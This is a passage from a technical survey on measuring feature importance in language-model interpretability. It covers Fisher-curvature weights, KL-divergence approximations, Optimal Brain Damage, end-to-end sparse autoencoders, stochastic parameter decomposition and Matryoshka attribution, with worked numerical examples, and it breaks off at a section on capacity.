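The slopes $w\cdot g_t$ average to zero under the model's own probabilities, but their squares do not. In the earlier example with "are" and "were", the loss changes by −0.2 nats per unit of log odds if "are" comes next and by 0.8 if "were" does. The model gives these words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the average slope is 0 and the average squared slope is 0.16. Multiplying half of 0.16 by the squared contribution, 1.386², gives 0.154 nats, the second-order estimate in the earlier table.

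This identity also makes the curvature practical to estimate. One can draw a token from the model's own predictions and run one backward pass, which gives the slope along every latent's direction. The average of the squared slopes over many draws approaches the exact curvature for each latent. Computing all of $G$ takes far more work. Wang and colleagues did so for GPT-2 small but had to approximate it for models with 8 billion parameters.

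### A multiplier for each feature

Now write the error as a sum over feature directions, $\delta = \sum_i \varepsilon_i w_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the error in the value of feature $i$. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \sum_i C_i\,\varepsilon_i^2 \;+\; \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i^{\top}G\,w_j)\,\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j, \qquad C_i = \tfrac12\,w_i^{\top}G\,w_i .$$

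The number $C_i$ is the *curvature weight* of feature $i$. We derived this split by feature from the formula above rather than taking it from the literature. The first sum in the split has the same form as the toy loss $\sum_i I_i(f_i - f_i')^2$, with $C_i$ in place of the importance weight $I_i$.

Like the importance weight, $C_i$ does not account for how often the feature is present. On inputs where the feature is absent, it measures how sharply the loss rises when the feature is wrongly switched on. Unlike the importance weight, $C_i$ has a unit, nats per squared unit of the feature's value, so it depends on how one scales the feature. If we double the length of $w_i$ and halve the feature's values, every prediction stays the same but $C_i$ becomes four times as large. The toy models avoid this problem by drawing all feature values from the same range.

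### What has to hold for the toy loss to follow

The expansion is reliable only when the errors are small. *GIF* (2026), which uses the same expansion to track how information flows through language models, notes that it does not bound the approximation error for a change of any fixed size. The toy loss applies to errors of any size, and importance weights have their most visible effect on large ones. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a toy network had to store 32 features in 8 dimensions, with importance weights of $0.9^i$ and each feature absent 95% of the time. The network dropped the ten least important features completely, so the error on each was about as large as the feature itself.

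The cross terms have to cancel. They would vanish for any errors if $w_i^{\top}G\,w_j$ were zero for every pair of distinct features, but this is impossible in superposition, where $n$ features share $m < n$ dimensions. The matrix of these products has rank at most $m$, so it can't be diagonal with every $C_i$ above zero. The errors must therefore be unrelated, so that the products $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ with $i \neq j$ average to zero.

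The three arrows in the plane show how much the cross terms can matter. Let $G$ be the identity matrix, so that every $C_i$ is 1/2, and let each feature's value be too high by 0.1. The first sum is then 0.015. But the three arrows cancel, so the activation has not changed and the true KL divergence is zero. The cross terms therefore sum to −0.015.

Finally, each feature needs a single weight for all inputs, but $G$ varies with the input through both $J$ and $P$. If a feature raises one token's logit by 1 per unit, its curvature weight is $P(1-P)/2$, where $P$ is that token's probability. This weight is 0.105 when $P$ is 0.7 and 0.005 when $P$ is 0.99. An average weight still gives the right total if the size of the errors is unrelated to the curvature, but it is too low if the errors occur mostly where the model's predictions are uncertain.

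### A three-token example

Suppose that only three tokens can come next, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that an error changes only the first logit. The quadratic estimate is then 0.105 times the square of the change:

| Change in the first logit | New probability of the first token | Quadratic estimate (nats) | True KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.864 | 0.105 | 0.090 |
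| +3 | 0.979 | 0.945 | 0.564 |
| −1 | 0.462 | 0.105 | 0.116 |
| −3 | 0.104 | 0.945 | 1.006 |

For a change of 1 in either direction, the estimate is off by less than a fifth. At +3 it is too high by two thirds. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) gives an exact formula that explains the gap. If $\Delta z$ is the change in the logits and $F_s$ is the Fisher matrix after a fraction $s$ of that change,

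$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 (1-s)\,\Delta z^{\top}F_s\,\Delta z\;ds .$$

The quadratic estimate keeps $F_s$ at its starting value. In the example, though, the curvature falls from 0.21 to 0.02 by the time the first token's probability reaches 0.979.

To estimate the effect of removing a feature from a trained network, we measure the curvature with the feature still present. Suppose the feature has raised the first logit by 3, so that the model gives the first token a probability of 0.979. The curvature is small here because the feature has made the model confident. The quadratic estimate for removing the feature is 0.092 nats, but the true KL divergence is 0.273 nats, about three times as much. Doubling the feature has the same quadratic estimate, because squaring the change discards its sign, but its true KL divergence is only 0.043 nats.

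The curvature weight and the ablation effect can rank features differently even when we measure both perfectly. A feature that makes a prediction nearly certain may have a large ablation effect but almost no curvature around that prediction. In a deep network, the Jacobian also changes as the feature is ablated, which can make the estimate too high or too low.

### Optimal Brain Damage

Researchers used the same expansion to shrink networks long before anyone applied it to features. In 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, asked which weights of a trained network one could delete with the least harm. They estimated the rise in the training error from deleting a weight with value $u_k$ as

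$$s_k = \tfrac12\,h_{kk}\,u_k^2,$$

where $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. They called $s_k$ its *saliency*. A feature's curvature weight times its squared value is the same estimate, applied to an activation instead of a weight.

The estimate assumes that training has converged, so the gradient is zero, that the effects of separate deletions add up, and that the error is close to quadratic. If the loss is the KL divergence from the original network's outputs, the gradient is zero at any stage of training, because the divergence is at its minimum when the network is unchanged. The other two assumptions correspond to the conditions above about cross terms and small errors.

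Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network with 2,578 adjustable parameters, trained on about 9,300 images of handwritten and printed digits. Deleting the parameters with the lowest saliency first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest parameters first. The sum of the saliencies predicted the rise in error well until they had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30%. They attributed the less accurate predictions after that to the neglected cross terms and to the larger values of the parameters being deleted. When they retrained the network after each round of deletions, performance barely changed until they had removed about 1,500 parameters.

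*Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) kept the cross terms and reported that the diagonal version often removes the wrong weights. The number of cross terms grows with the square of the number of items, so keeping them all is much harder for a dictionary of many thousands of latents. Zhang and Wang add the diagonal term to attribution patching as a second-order correction, and point out that the cross terms do not affect a ranking of components patched one at a time. The cross terms do matter when adding up the effects of many errors, as the toy loss does.

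### How few directions the output depends on

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested the quadratic formula on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They pushed the activations along 64 random directions at 14 strengths, from 0.3 to 128, and compared the predicted KL divergence with the observed one. The two agreed closely, but the predictions span a factor of about 180,000. Over such a wide range, an estimate can follow the general trend and still be as far off as it was in the three-token example.

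They also measured how unevenly the sensitivity is spread over the dimensions. If the eigenvalues of $G$ are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, the effective number of sensitive directions is

$$\frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

which equals the full number of dimensions when all the eigenvalues are equal, and 1 when only one is above zero. The median was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions. It was lowest in the early layers, at 8 to 13. Wang and colleagues found a milder concentration in GPT-2 small, with an effective rank between 2 and 17% of the dimensions, depending on the layer.

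These figures each describe one context. Shafran and Geva found that the sensitive directions change between contexts. A feature that hardly matters in one sentence may therefore matter in another, and a single curvature weight averages over these differences.

High sensitivity also doesn't show that a direction has the effect its label suggests, because the curvature weight measures any change in the predictions, whether or not it relates to the label. Shafran and Geva gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and added a direction for "green" at different positions. The output was most sensitive at the last position, but most of the direction's effect there went to other tokens. Adding it at the earlier word "green" raised the probability of "green" 3.2 times as much.

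### Feature directions and random directions

If the curvature weight measures something like importance, the output should be more sensitive along feature directions than along arbitrary ones. Shafran and Geva compared directions for 50 concepts with random directions of equal length. They computed one set of concept directions by subtracting the average activation on neutral texts from the average on texts about the concept. The output was 90% more sensitive along these than along the random directions. The curvature weight is proportional to the square of this sensitivity, so at a single position it would be about 3.6 times as large. The output was only 38% more sensitive along directions from linear probes trained to detect the same concepts than along random ones.

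The comparison depends heavily on how the random directions are chosen. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a uniformly random direction mostly points where they hardly vary. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore added a fairer baseline, the difference between two artificial activations drawn with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Over about 2 million tokens, they pushed the activations at a middle layer of GPT-2 small along many directions and recorded the average KL divergence.

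Lee and Heimersheim found that every kind of SAE latent they tested had more effect than evenly drawn random directions. Compared with the fairer baseline, latents from SAEs that use few latents at a time had more effect, but latents from less sparse SAEs could have less. Latents from end-to-end SAEs, which learn from the network's output, had no more effect than those from ordinary SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end training spreads the latents' directions more evenly over the space, including the parts that the output is insensitive to.

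They tested only latents that were inactive in the text, so the results cover switching a latent on, not removing one. The two probably have very different effects. Lee and Heimersheim cite an earlier experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in which removing latents had a much greater effect than doubling them. The softmax alone produces this kind of asymmetry. In the three-token example, the effect was 0.273 nats for removal and 0.043 for doubling.

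### Flat regions around real activations

The curvature at a real activation may also be a poor guide to what happens further away. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) reports rotating activations at an early layer of GPT-2 small towards random targets. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, but it rose immediately when the rotation started from an artificial activation with realistic statistics. This contrast is better evidence that the network is unusually stable around real activations than the flat start alone, since any quadratic curve is nearly flat close to its minimum.

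Such a plateau could be a form of error correction. Interference adds a little noise to many features at once, and a network that computes with features in superposition would perform better if small amounts of this noise did not affect its output. The curvature weight would then be low even for a feature that matters a lot once it is clearly present.

Editing an activation with a dictionary may also move it off the plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no plateaus around artificial activations built from SAE latents, even though GPT-2 was more sensitive to moves towards them than to moves towards random activations.

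Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether the shape of the plateau fits a quadratic formula. They rotated early activations towards one direction, then towards another, and then towards mixtures of the two. For each they recorded how far they had to go before the activations near the end of the network changed by a set amount. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the two parts of a mixture at that point, each divided by the distance needed along that direction alone. They fitted the exponent $q$ in

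$$u_1^{\,q} + u_2^{\,q} = 1 .$$

Under a quadratic formula $q$ is 2. A larger value means that a mixture has to go further than either pure direction. In Gemma-2-9B they found:

| Kind of direction | Median $q$ |
|---|---|
| Differences between contrasting texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.30 |
| The most active SAE latents | 2.19 |
| Directions found by maximising the effect on later layers | 2.16 |
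| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.02 |
| Random directions | 2.02 |
| Directions of greatest variance in the activations | 1.97 |

The result for contrasting texts also held in five other models and with the KL divergence of the output as the measure. In a toy network with known features, $q$ was between 3 and 3.4 along the true features and fell towards 2 as the direction turned away from them. The values for language models may therefore be too low, because their feature directions are only approximately right.

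This limits the curvature weight. $G$ has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the layer has dimensions, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that a quadratic formula cannot make every feature direction more sensitive than the mixtures when there are more features than dimensions. For a single pair, the departure from a quadratic is small. At $q = 2.3$, an even mixture of two directions has to go only about 5% further than a pure one to have the same effect. If the same rule held for 100 directions, an even mixture of them would have to go 35% further, so interference spread over many features would do less damage than the curvature weights predict.

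Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say that the plateaus could have other causes, such as a general robustness that training produces. In preliminary experiments, they found directions with a high $q$ that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Weighting reconstruction errors by their effect

An ordinary SAE minimises the squared length of its error, which is equivalent to assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction. But Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found in *Features that Make a Difference* that the effect of a perturbation on a model's loss can vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction. An SAE may therefore use many latents to remove errors that hardly affect the model's predictions.

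A direct remedy is to replace the squared length of the error $e(x)$ with $\tfrac12\,e(x)^{\top}G\,e(x)$. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* uses a penalty of this kind, but to train a student network to imitate a teacher. It penalises differences between the two networks' activations according to how much those differences would change the teacher's predictions.

Olmo and colleagues found that putting gradients into an SAE's loss tended to be unstable and expensive. They kept the ordinary squared error and changed which latents the SAE may use. On each token, their SAE keeps the $k$ latents with the largest values of

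$$z_j\,\big(1 + \beta\,|d_j\cdot\nabla_x L|\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a constant, set to 100,000. Apart from that constant, the second part is the size of the first-order estimate for removing the latent. The curvature weight depends on the same slopes, but squares them and averages over the tokens that the model expects, while this rule uses only the token that actually came next.

These SAEs were trained on about 14 million tokens at one layer of GPT-2 small. For the same number of active latents, their reconstructions were about as accurate as those of an ordinary SAE that keeps the $k$ largest latents, and they raised the model's loss slightly less. With 32 active latents, 34% of the dictionary was unused, compared with 43% for the ordinary SAE. The clearest difference was in steering, where adding a latent's direction to the activations raised the probability of the tokens it pointed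 towards by more than five times as much, on average, as it did with the ordinary SAE. But when $\beta$ was too large, both the reconstruction and the model's loss got worse, so the SAE still needed the size of the activations as well as the gradient.

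## Training dictionaries and masks on the network's output

Olmo and colleagues used gradients to choose among latents but still trained their SAEs to reduce squared error. A few months earlier, Braun and colleagues had tried dropping the squared error and training SAEs to preserve the network's predictions. A direction then enters the dictionary because of its effect on the output. Later methods use similar training to learn a number for each component of a network.

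### The end-to-end SAE

Larger dictionaries keep splitting features, and a large enough one could give every input its own latent. Braun and colleagues argue that many latents in an SAE trained on squared error may therefore represent distinctions the network hardly uses. Training on squared error would do no harm if the activations contained a small, fixed set of features, because the SAE would find them all.

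They call a feature *functionally important* if it is important for explaining the network's behaviour on the training distribution. They apply this definition to the dictionary as a whole, by asking how few latents it needs to preserve the network's predictions, rather than scoring each feature.

Let $x$ be the activations at the SAE's layer, $\hat x$ the SAE's reconstruction and $z_j$ the values of its latents. Let $y$ be the network's original token probabilities and $\hat y$ the probabilities when $\hat x$ replaces $x$. The ordinary SAE, which Braun and colleagues call *local*, minimises

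$$L_{\text{local}} = \|x-\hat x\|^2 + \phi\sum_j z_j .$$

The *end-to-end SAE* minimises

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\sum_j z_j .$$

The third version also asks the activations at later layers to stay close to their original values. For an SAE at layer $l$ of a network with $N$ layers, it minimises

$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\sum_j z_j + \frac{\beta}{N-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{N-1}\|\hat x^{(k)}-x^{(k)}\|^2 .$$

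In each training step, the network runs once normally and once with the SAE's reconstruction replacing the original activations, without the error term that ablation experiments keep. The gradient of the KL divergence between the two outputs passes back through the later layers to update the SAE, while the network's weights stay frozen.

Braun and colleagues trained all three kinds on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with 46,080 latents each. At layer 6 they compared three SAEs that raised the network's loss by similar amounts:

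| Training loss | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed only 40% as many active latents as the local one for the same increase in loss. With about 40 active latents per token, the local SAE raised the loss by 0.228 nats and the end-to-end SAE by 0.099. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the local SAEs more compute, through larger dictionaries or twice the data, did not noticeably close the gap. The comparison somewhat favours the end-to-end SAEs, since they are trained to minimise almost the same quantity it measures. In automated scoring, the latents of the end-to-end version with downstream reconstruction were no harder to interpret than the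 local SAE's.

The clearest case of wasted latents comes from layer 10, where activations vary most along a single direction that the local SAE reconstructs faithfully. In a map of the two dictionaries, Braun and colleagues found a region with 593 latents from the local SAE and only 2 from the output-trained SAE with downstream reconstruction. The latents in this region had no common meaning, but they all pointed partly away from the dominant direction. To test whether this direction mattered, the researchers replaced the activations' component along it with that from another text, everywhere except at the first token. This changed the network's output by a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats, less than for any other of the 30 directions of greatest variance. The output-trained SAE reconstructed the direction well at the first token and poorly elsewhere.

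### Different dictionaries with the same output

An SAE can preserve the network's output without preserving its intermediate activations. The end-to-end SAE matched the network's predictions about as well as the local one, but the activations at every later layer were much further from their original values. At positions after the first token, its reconstructions at layer 6 had on average 31% of the original length, compared with 92% for the local SAE. Later layers normalise their input, so they can undo much of this shrinkage. But the shortened activation is also smaller relative to what later layers add, so the network may reach the same predictions by a different computation. Adding the downstream term to the loss made the errors in later layers almost as small as the local SAE's.

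Braun and colleagues also found that two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random initializations learned quite different directions, although they performed almost equally well. Local SAEs and those trained with downstream reconstruction were much more consistent.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report the same contrast for *transcoders*, dictionaries that predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. In a language model with 67 million parameters, they matched each latent with its closest counterpart in a transcoder trained from a different random start. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for transcoders trained on each layer's activations and 0.44 for those trained on the model's output.

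They also found that output training can lead dictionaries to compensate for one another's errors. They replaced all four of the model's feed-forward layers with transcoders at once and tested two setups. In the first, each transcoder read the original model's activations. In the second, it read activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Faithful copies of the layers should do about equally well in both. Transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 nats when tested on them, but by 2.9 to 3.5 nats when tested on activations with errors. Transcoders trained on activations with errors raised the loss by as little as 0.32 nats when tested the same way, but by 1.6 to 2.2 nats when tested on the original activations.

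Training a dictionary on the network's output makes it harder to judge a feature's importance from that dictionary. A latent may be essential to the predictions because it corrects an error that another latent introduced and that the original network never made.

### A short fine-tune

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, asked how much output training an SAE needs. He trained SAEs on squared error for most of the run and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, using

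$$L = \tfrac12\left(\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{current squared error}}{\text{current KL}} .$$

Resetting $\alpha$ on every batch keeps the two terms equal in size. Without this adjustment, they differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model and layer.

The short fine-tune removed 20 to 50% of the rise in cross-entropy that the SAEs caused. In Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat 500 million tokens of training on both terms when the SAE used 40, 80 or 160 latents per token, and did worse only at 20. Karvonen's full-length runs kept the squared error at the SAE's own layer in the loss, so they do not test the pure end-to-end loss.

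Several other repairs worked. Chen and colleagues left the SAE unchanged and slightly adjusted the language model around it. Another method passes the SAE's output through a small extra layer, and it achieved about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning. But adding such a layer to an already fine-tuned SAE brought almost no further gain. If the methods had been fixing different problems, their gains should have added up. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share an error that is easy to correct.

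The strongest support for this is that a rank-2 adapter, which adds only a rank-2 matrix to each of the SAE's weight matrices, captured more than half of the fine-tune's gain. A rank-2 change to the decoder can shift the latents' directions only within one shared plane, so it can't individually replace thousands of latents with different features. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from a correction that many latents share.

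But training on the output from the beginning seems to produce a different dictionary. Karvonen compared the SAEs on SAEBench, a set of tests of how well latents isolate known concepts. SAEs trained on both terms throughout scored markedly lower on several tests than those trained on squared error, though their cross-entropy was similar. He suggests that they may have found fundamentally different features, or that training suffered because output training has to process tokens in order instead of shuffling them. The second explanation looks weaker, since the SAEs trained on squared error in this comparison appear to have seen the text in the same order.

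The short fine-tune had mixed effects on SAEBench scores. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on activity did better on the tests of whether single latents track a concept and whether editing a latent changes one attribute of an entity without disturbing others, but worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. For SAEs that keep the $k$ largest latents, the changes were smaller, and some went in the opposite direction.

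The better loss and the different latents therefore seem to have separate causes. A shared error accounts for much of the loss, while the latents vary because many dictionaries can produce nearly the same predictions. If a latent appears only in an output-trained dictionary, that alone is weak evidence that the original network relies on it.

### What a latent's survival reveals

End-to-end training selects latents without assigning any of them a measure of importance. We can still infer something from the fact that a latent is in use, because the sparsity penalty charges for it. If training has reached the best possible dictionary, then deleting latent $j$ and leaving everything else in place can't lower the total loss. The resulting rise in the KL divergence must therefore be at least as large as the saving on the penalty:

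$$\Delta \mathrm{KL}_j \;\geq\; \phi\,\mathbb{E}[z_j].$$

The right-hand side is the sparsity penalty for using the latent. For the end-to-end SAE in the table above, $\phi$ was 3/768, or about 0.0039 nats per unit of activation. To offset its penalty, a latent with an average value of 5 when active would have to reduce the KL divergence by at least 0.02 nats on the tokens where it is active.

The quadratic approximation to the KL divergence shows how little this reveals about latents that survive easily. Suppose a feature has value $f$ and curvature weight $C$, and one latent represents it alone. Minimising $C(f-z)^2+\phi z$ gives

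$$z = f - \frac{\phi}{2C},$$

or zero if this is negative. For a feature with value 5, three different curvature weights give:

| Curvature weight $C$ | Latent's value $z$ | Reduction in KL (nats) | Price paid (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 3.05 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 4.80 | 0.250 | 0.019 |

The first feature is too unimportant to represent. The other two each have a latent, although one reduces the KL divergence twelve times as much as the other. In principle, we could calculate the curvature weight from the shrinkage, $\phi/2C$, but in a real network we don't know the true value $f$ to compare with $z$.

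How often a feature occurs does not affect this calculation, because a feature that occurs half as often brings half the total benefit and half the total penalty. Whether a feature survives therefore depends on how much it matters when it is present, as long as the dictionary has latents to spare. Otherwise, common features have an advantage because there are not enough latents for every feature.

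In practice, the bound is only a rough guide, because training may not find the best dictionary and the rise in the KL divergence depends on which other latents can compensate. The shrinkage described above also weakens the sparsity penalty, since later layers rescale their input and an end-to-end SAE can therefore make all its latents smaller without changing their effect. SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest latents have no fixed penalty per latent. Instead, a latent has to reduce the KL divergence more than the one it displaces on the same token.

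### Learning how far a component can be removed

Some methods do learn a number for each component. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, apply the idea to a network's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

where each *subcomponent* reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. The sum can have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so the subcomponents can represent computations in superposition.

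For each input, every subcomponent receives a *causal importance* $g_c$ between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that one can remove any fraction of the subcomponent without changing the output, and a value of 1 means that all of it has to stay. Testing every possible combination of removals would be impossible, so a very small network learns to predict $g_c$ from how strongly the input activates the subcomponent. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

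$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ uniform between 0 and 1},$$

and compares the masked network's output with the original. The complete loss is

$$L = L_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 L_{\text{all layers}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{one layer}} + \beta_3 \sum_c |g_c|^p .$$

The first term keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. The next two measure how much the output changes when the masks apply to the whole network or to one layer at a time. The last term pushes every $g_c$ towards zero, because otherwise training could assign high importance to every subcomponent.

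We can work out what kind of number this produces in a simple case. Suppose that a single subcomponent affects the output, that removing all of it causes an output error of $a$, and that removing a fraction $s$ causes an error of $as^2$. The average error over the random masks is then $a(1-g)^2/3$. With $p=1$ and a combined weight $\beta$ on the output error, training minimises

$$\frac{\beta a(1-g)^2}{3} + \beta_3\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = 1 - \frac{3\kappa}{2a}, \quad \kappa = \frac{\beta_3}{\beta},$$

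or zero if this is negative. Here $\kappa$ is the price of importance:

| Error from full removal, in multiples of $\kappa$ | Causal importance $g$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.70 |
| 15 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 0.99 |

Causal importance thus distinguishes between components whose effects are close to the penalty, but it barely distinguishes an effect of 15 times the penalty from one of 150 times. It is better at indicating whether a component matters than how much it matters.

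In the same paper, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a toy network that computes functions of 100 features with only 50 neurons, and the result depended strongly on the size of the penalty on importance. At a moderate penalty, each feature had one important subcomponent in the input weights. When the penalty was too low, several subcomponents counted as important for the same feature, and when it was too high, the importance values fell far below 1 and the output error rose.

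The method recovered the known structure of toy models of superposition. In networks with 5 features in 2 dimensions and 40 features in 10, it found one subcomponent for each feature's direction. The average cosine similarity with the true directions was 1.000, and the lengths were within about 1% of the true ones. But the method would not recover the importance weights of such a network, because its loss compares the masked output with the original output without using those weights. If a network stores two features in the same way, one with weight 1 and one with weight 0.1, both have the same causal importance when they are present with the same value.

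### Causal importance in a language model

Random masks rarely hit the worst combination of removals, so in the 2026 version of the method, Bushnaq and colleagues also search adversarially for masks that damage the output most, and train the decomposition to withstand them. They add a second penalty, whose size per use of a subcomponent grows with the logarithm of the number of uses. The penalty per use is therefore about three times as high for a subcomponent needed on 1,000 tokens of a batch as for one needed on 10. This makes causal importance depend partly on frequency, unlike the importance weight of a toy model.

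Unlike single ablations, the method does not overlook interchangeable components, because it requires every combination of removals to be harmless. If two interchangeable subcomponents both had a causal importance of 0, the random masks would sometimes remove too much of both, so their importances must sum to at least 1. When $p=1$, giving 1 to one and 0 to the other incurs the same penalty as giving 0.5 to each. The uneven split has the lower penalty when $p$ is smaller, and the even split when $p$ is larger. The pair's total importance is therefore meaningful in this case, but how it is divided is a by-product of the penalty.

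If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both is harmless but removing only one is not, so both count as important. The cancelling latents that Delisle and Tan found would have the same problem. Here, however, training also adjusts the subcomponents, so penalizing both members of a cancelling pair discourages such pairs.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to the model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 were ever used, and an average of 205 had a causal importance above zero at each position in the text. The model's normal loss was 2.71 nats. Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raised it to 2.94, which the model had reached after about 12% of its training. Random masks, which also keep parts of the other subcomponents, gave 2.84.

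A causal importance of zero did not guarantee that a subcomponent was irrelevant. The adversary could alter only what was rated unimportant, but after it had improved its masks for 20 steps, the masked model's KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats. After 160 steps it was 25 nats, which means the masked model's predictions were useless. Bushnaq and colleagues add that complete resistance to such masks would not necessarily be desirable.

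The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the researchers increased the number available eightfold, while the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. This stability is an advantage over counting the latents that survive in an SAE, because that count changes with the size of the dictionary.

Different random starts still gave different subcomponents. The average similarity to the closest counterpart in another run was about 0.5 for the directions that subcomponents read or write, and 0.28 for the whole matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally good decompositions. But it means a causal importance often belongs to a subcomponent that a second run would not produce in the same form.

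### Matryoshka attribution

The methods above have to fix how strongly to penalize importance before training. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) replaces this penalty with a limit on how many components to keep, which changes at every step. It takes an existing set of components, such as attention heads, neurons or SAE latents, and learns the order in which to keep them. Each larger selection contains the smaller ones, so the method is named after Russian nesting dolls.

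Every component $i$ starts with a score $s_i$ of zero. At each step, the method draws a random budget $k$ between 1 and one less than the number of components, and gives each component the mask

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k,$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and $c_k$ is the constant that makes the masks add up to $k$. The component's value becomes a mixture, with a share $\alpha_i$ of its own value and a share $1-\alpha_i$ of the value it has on a matched input. The model then makes its prediction, and gradient descent adjusts the scores to lower

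$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[L(\text{model with masks } \alpha^{(k)})\big].$$

For example, let three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2:

| Budget | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| $k=2$ | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

A larger budget raises every mask but leaves their order unchanged. The method therefore learns one ranking for all budgets instead of training a separate set of masks for each level of sparsity.

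This also credits components that back each other up. Suppose two components are interchangeable and a third has no function. With a budget of 1, any share of the mask given to the third is unavailable to the other two, so training lowers the third's score relative to theirs.

Arora and colleagues tested the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well methods find the parts of a model that produce its answer on tasks such as the one with Mary and John. The main score measures how much of the original difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers remains as the number of retained parts varies. A selection that exactly reproduced the full model at every size would score about 1. When used to score connections between components, Matryoshka attribution averaged 5.6 on the benchmark's hidden test set, compared with 1.95 for the second-best entry.

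A score this far above 1 means the reduced model favours the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. The method has kept parts that support the answer and dropped those that oppose it, so the reduced model does not reproduce the full model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues recognise this weakness and add a second score, which counts how often the reduced model still prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small selections. On this measure, their method was better than integrated gradients or slightly worse, depending on the kind of component. It could beat integrated gradients by drawing small budgets more often, though this worsened the first score somewhat.

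They also applied it to SAE latents in Llama-3.1-8B, giving a separate score to each latent at each token and to the SAE's error term. It again had the highest main score of the methods compared. These experiments used narrow tasks with pairs of matched prompts, so they show which latents separate one prompt from its partner, not which ones reduce the loss on ordinary text.

The method is closely related to integrated gradients. At the start, all the masks are equal, so choosing a random budget amounts to choosing a random point on the path between the two inputs. Arora and colleagues prove that the expected first step of plain gradient descent is proportional to each component's integrated gradient minus the average over all components, apart from a small error that shrinks as the number of components grows. A point a fraction $t$ of the way along the path has weight $6t(1-t)$, so the middle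 counts most. In later steps the masks are no longer equal, and the scores begin to reflect how components work together.

The final scores have no units, and only the differences between them affect the result, because adding 10 to every score lowers $c_k$ by 10 and leaves every mask unchanged. Those differences don't measure loss. With some settings of the common training algorithm Adam, the first update depends on how often, across the budgets, a component is more useful than average, but not on how much more useful it is. The score of a component that helps slightly at every budget can then rise faster than the score of one that helps a lot at a few.

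Arora and colleagues also tried the method on a toy network in which the useful connections are known. The network maps 128 inputs to 128 outputs through 16 dimensions, giving 16,384 connections between them. Many are *interference weights*, which the task does not require but which appear because the features' directions overlap. Both Matryoshka attribution and a version of integrated gradients identified the needed connections far better than rankings by weight size or by how often inputs and outputs were active together. Their rankings also agreed almost perfectly with the change in loss from removing one connection at a time. The two methods differed more when the researchers removed many connections together, where Matryoshka attribution gave the cleanest results and ranked even the interference weights by how much they helped.

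## Inferring importance from what a network keeps

A layer has a limited number of dimensions, and training divides them among the features. If training found the division with the lowest loss, we could work backwards from each feature's share to its importance. This would estimate how much representing the feature lowers the loss, without deleting anything from the network. We could also compare networks of different sizes and infer importance from how the loss falls as they grow.

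### Capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define a feature's share, or *capacity*, as

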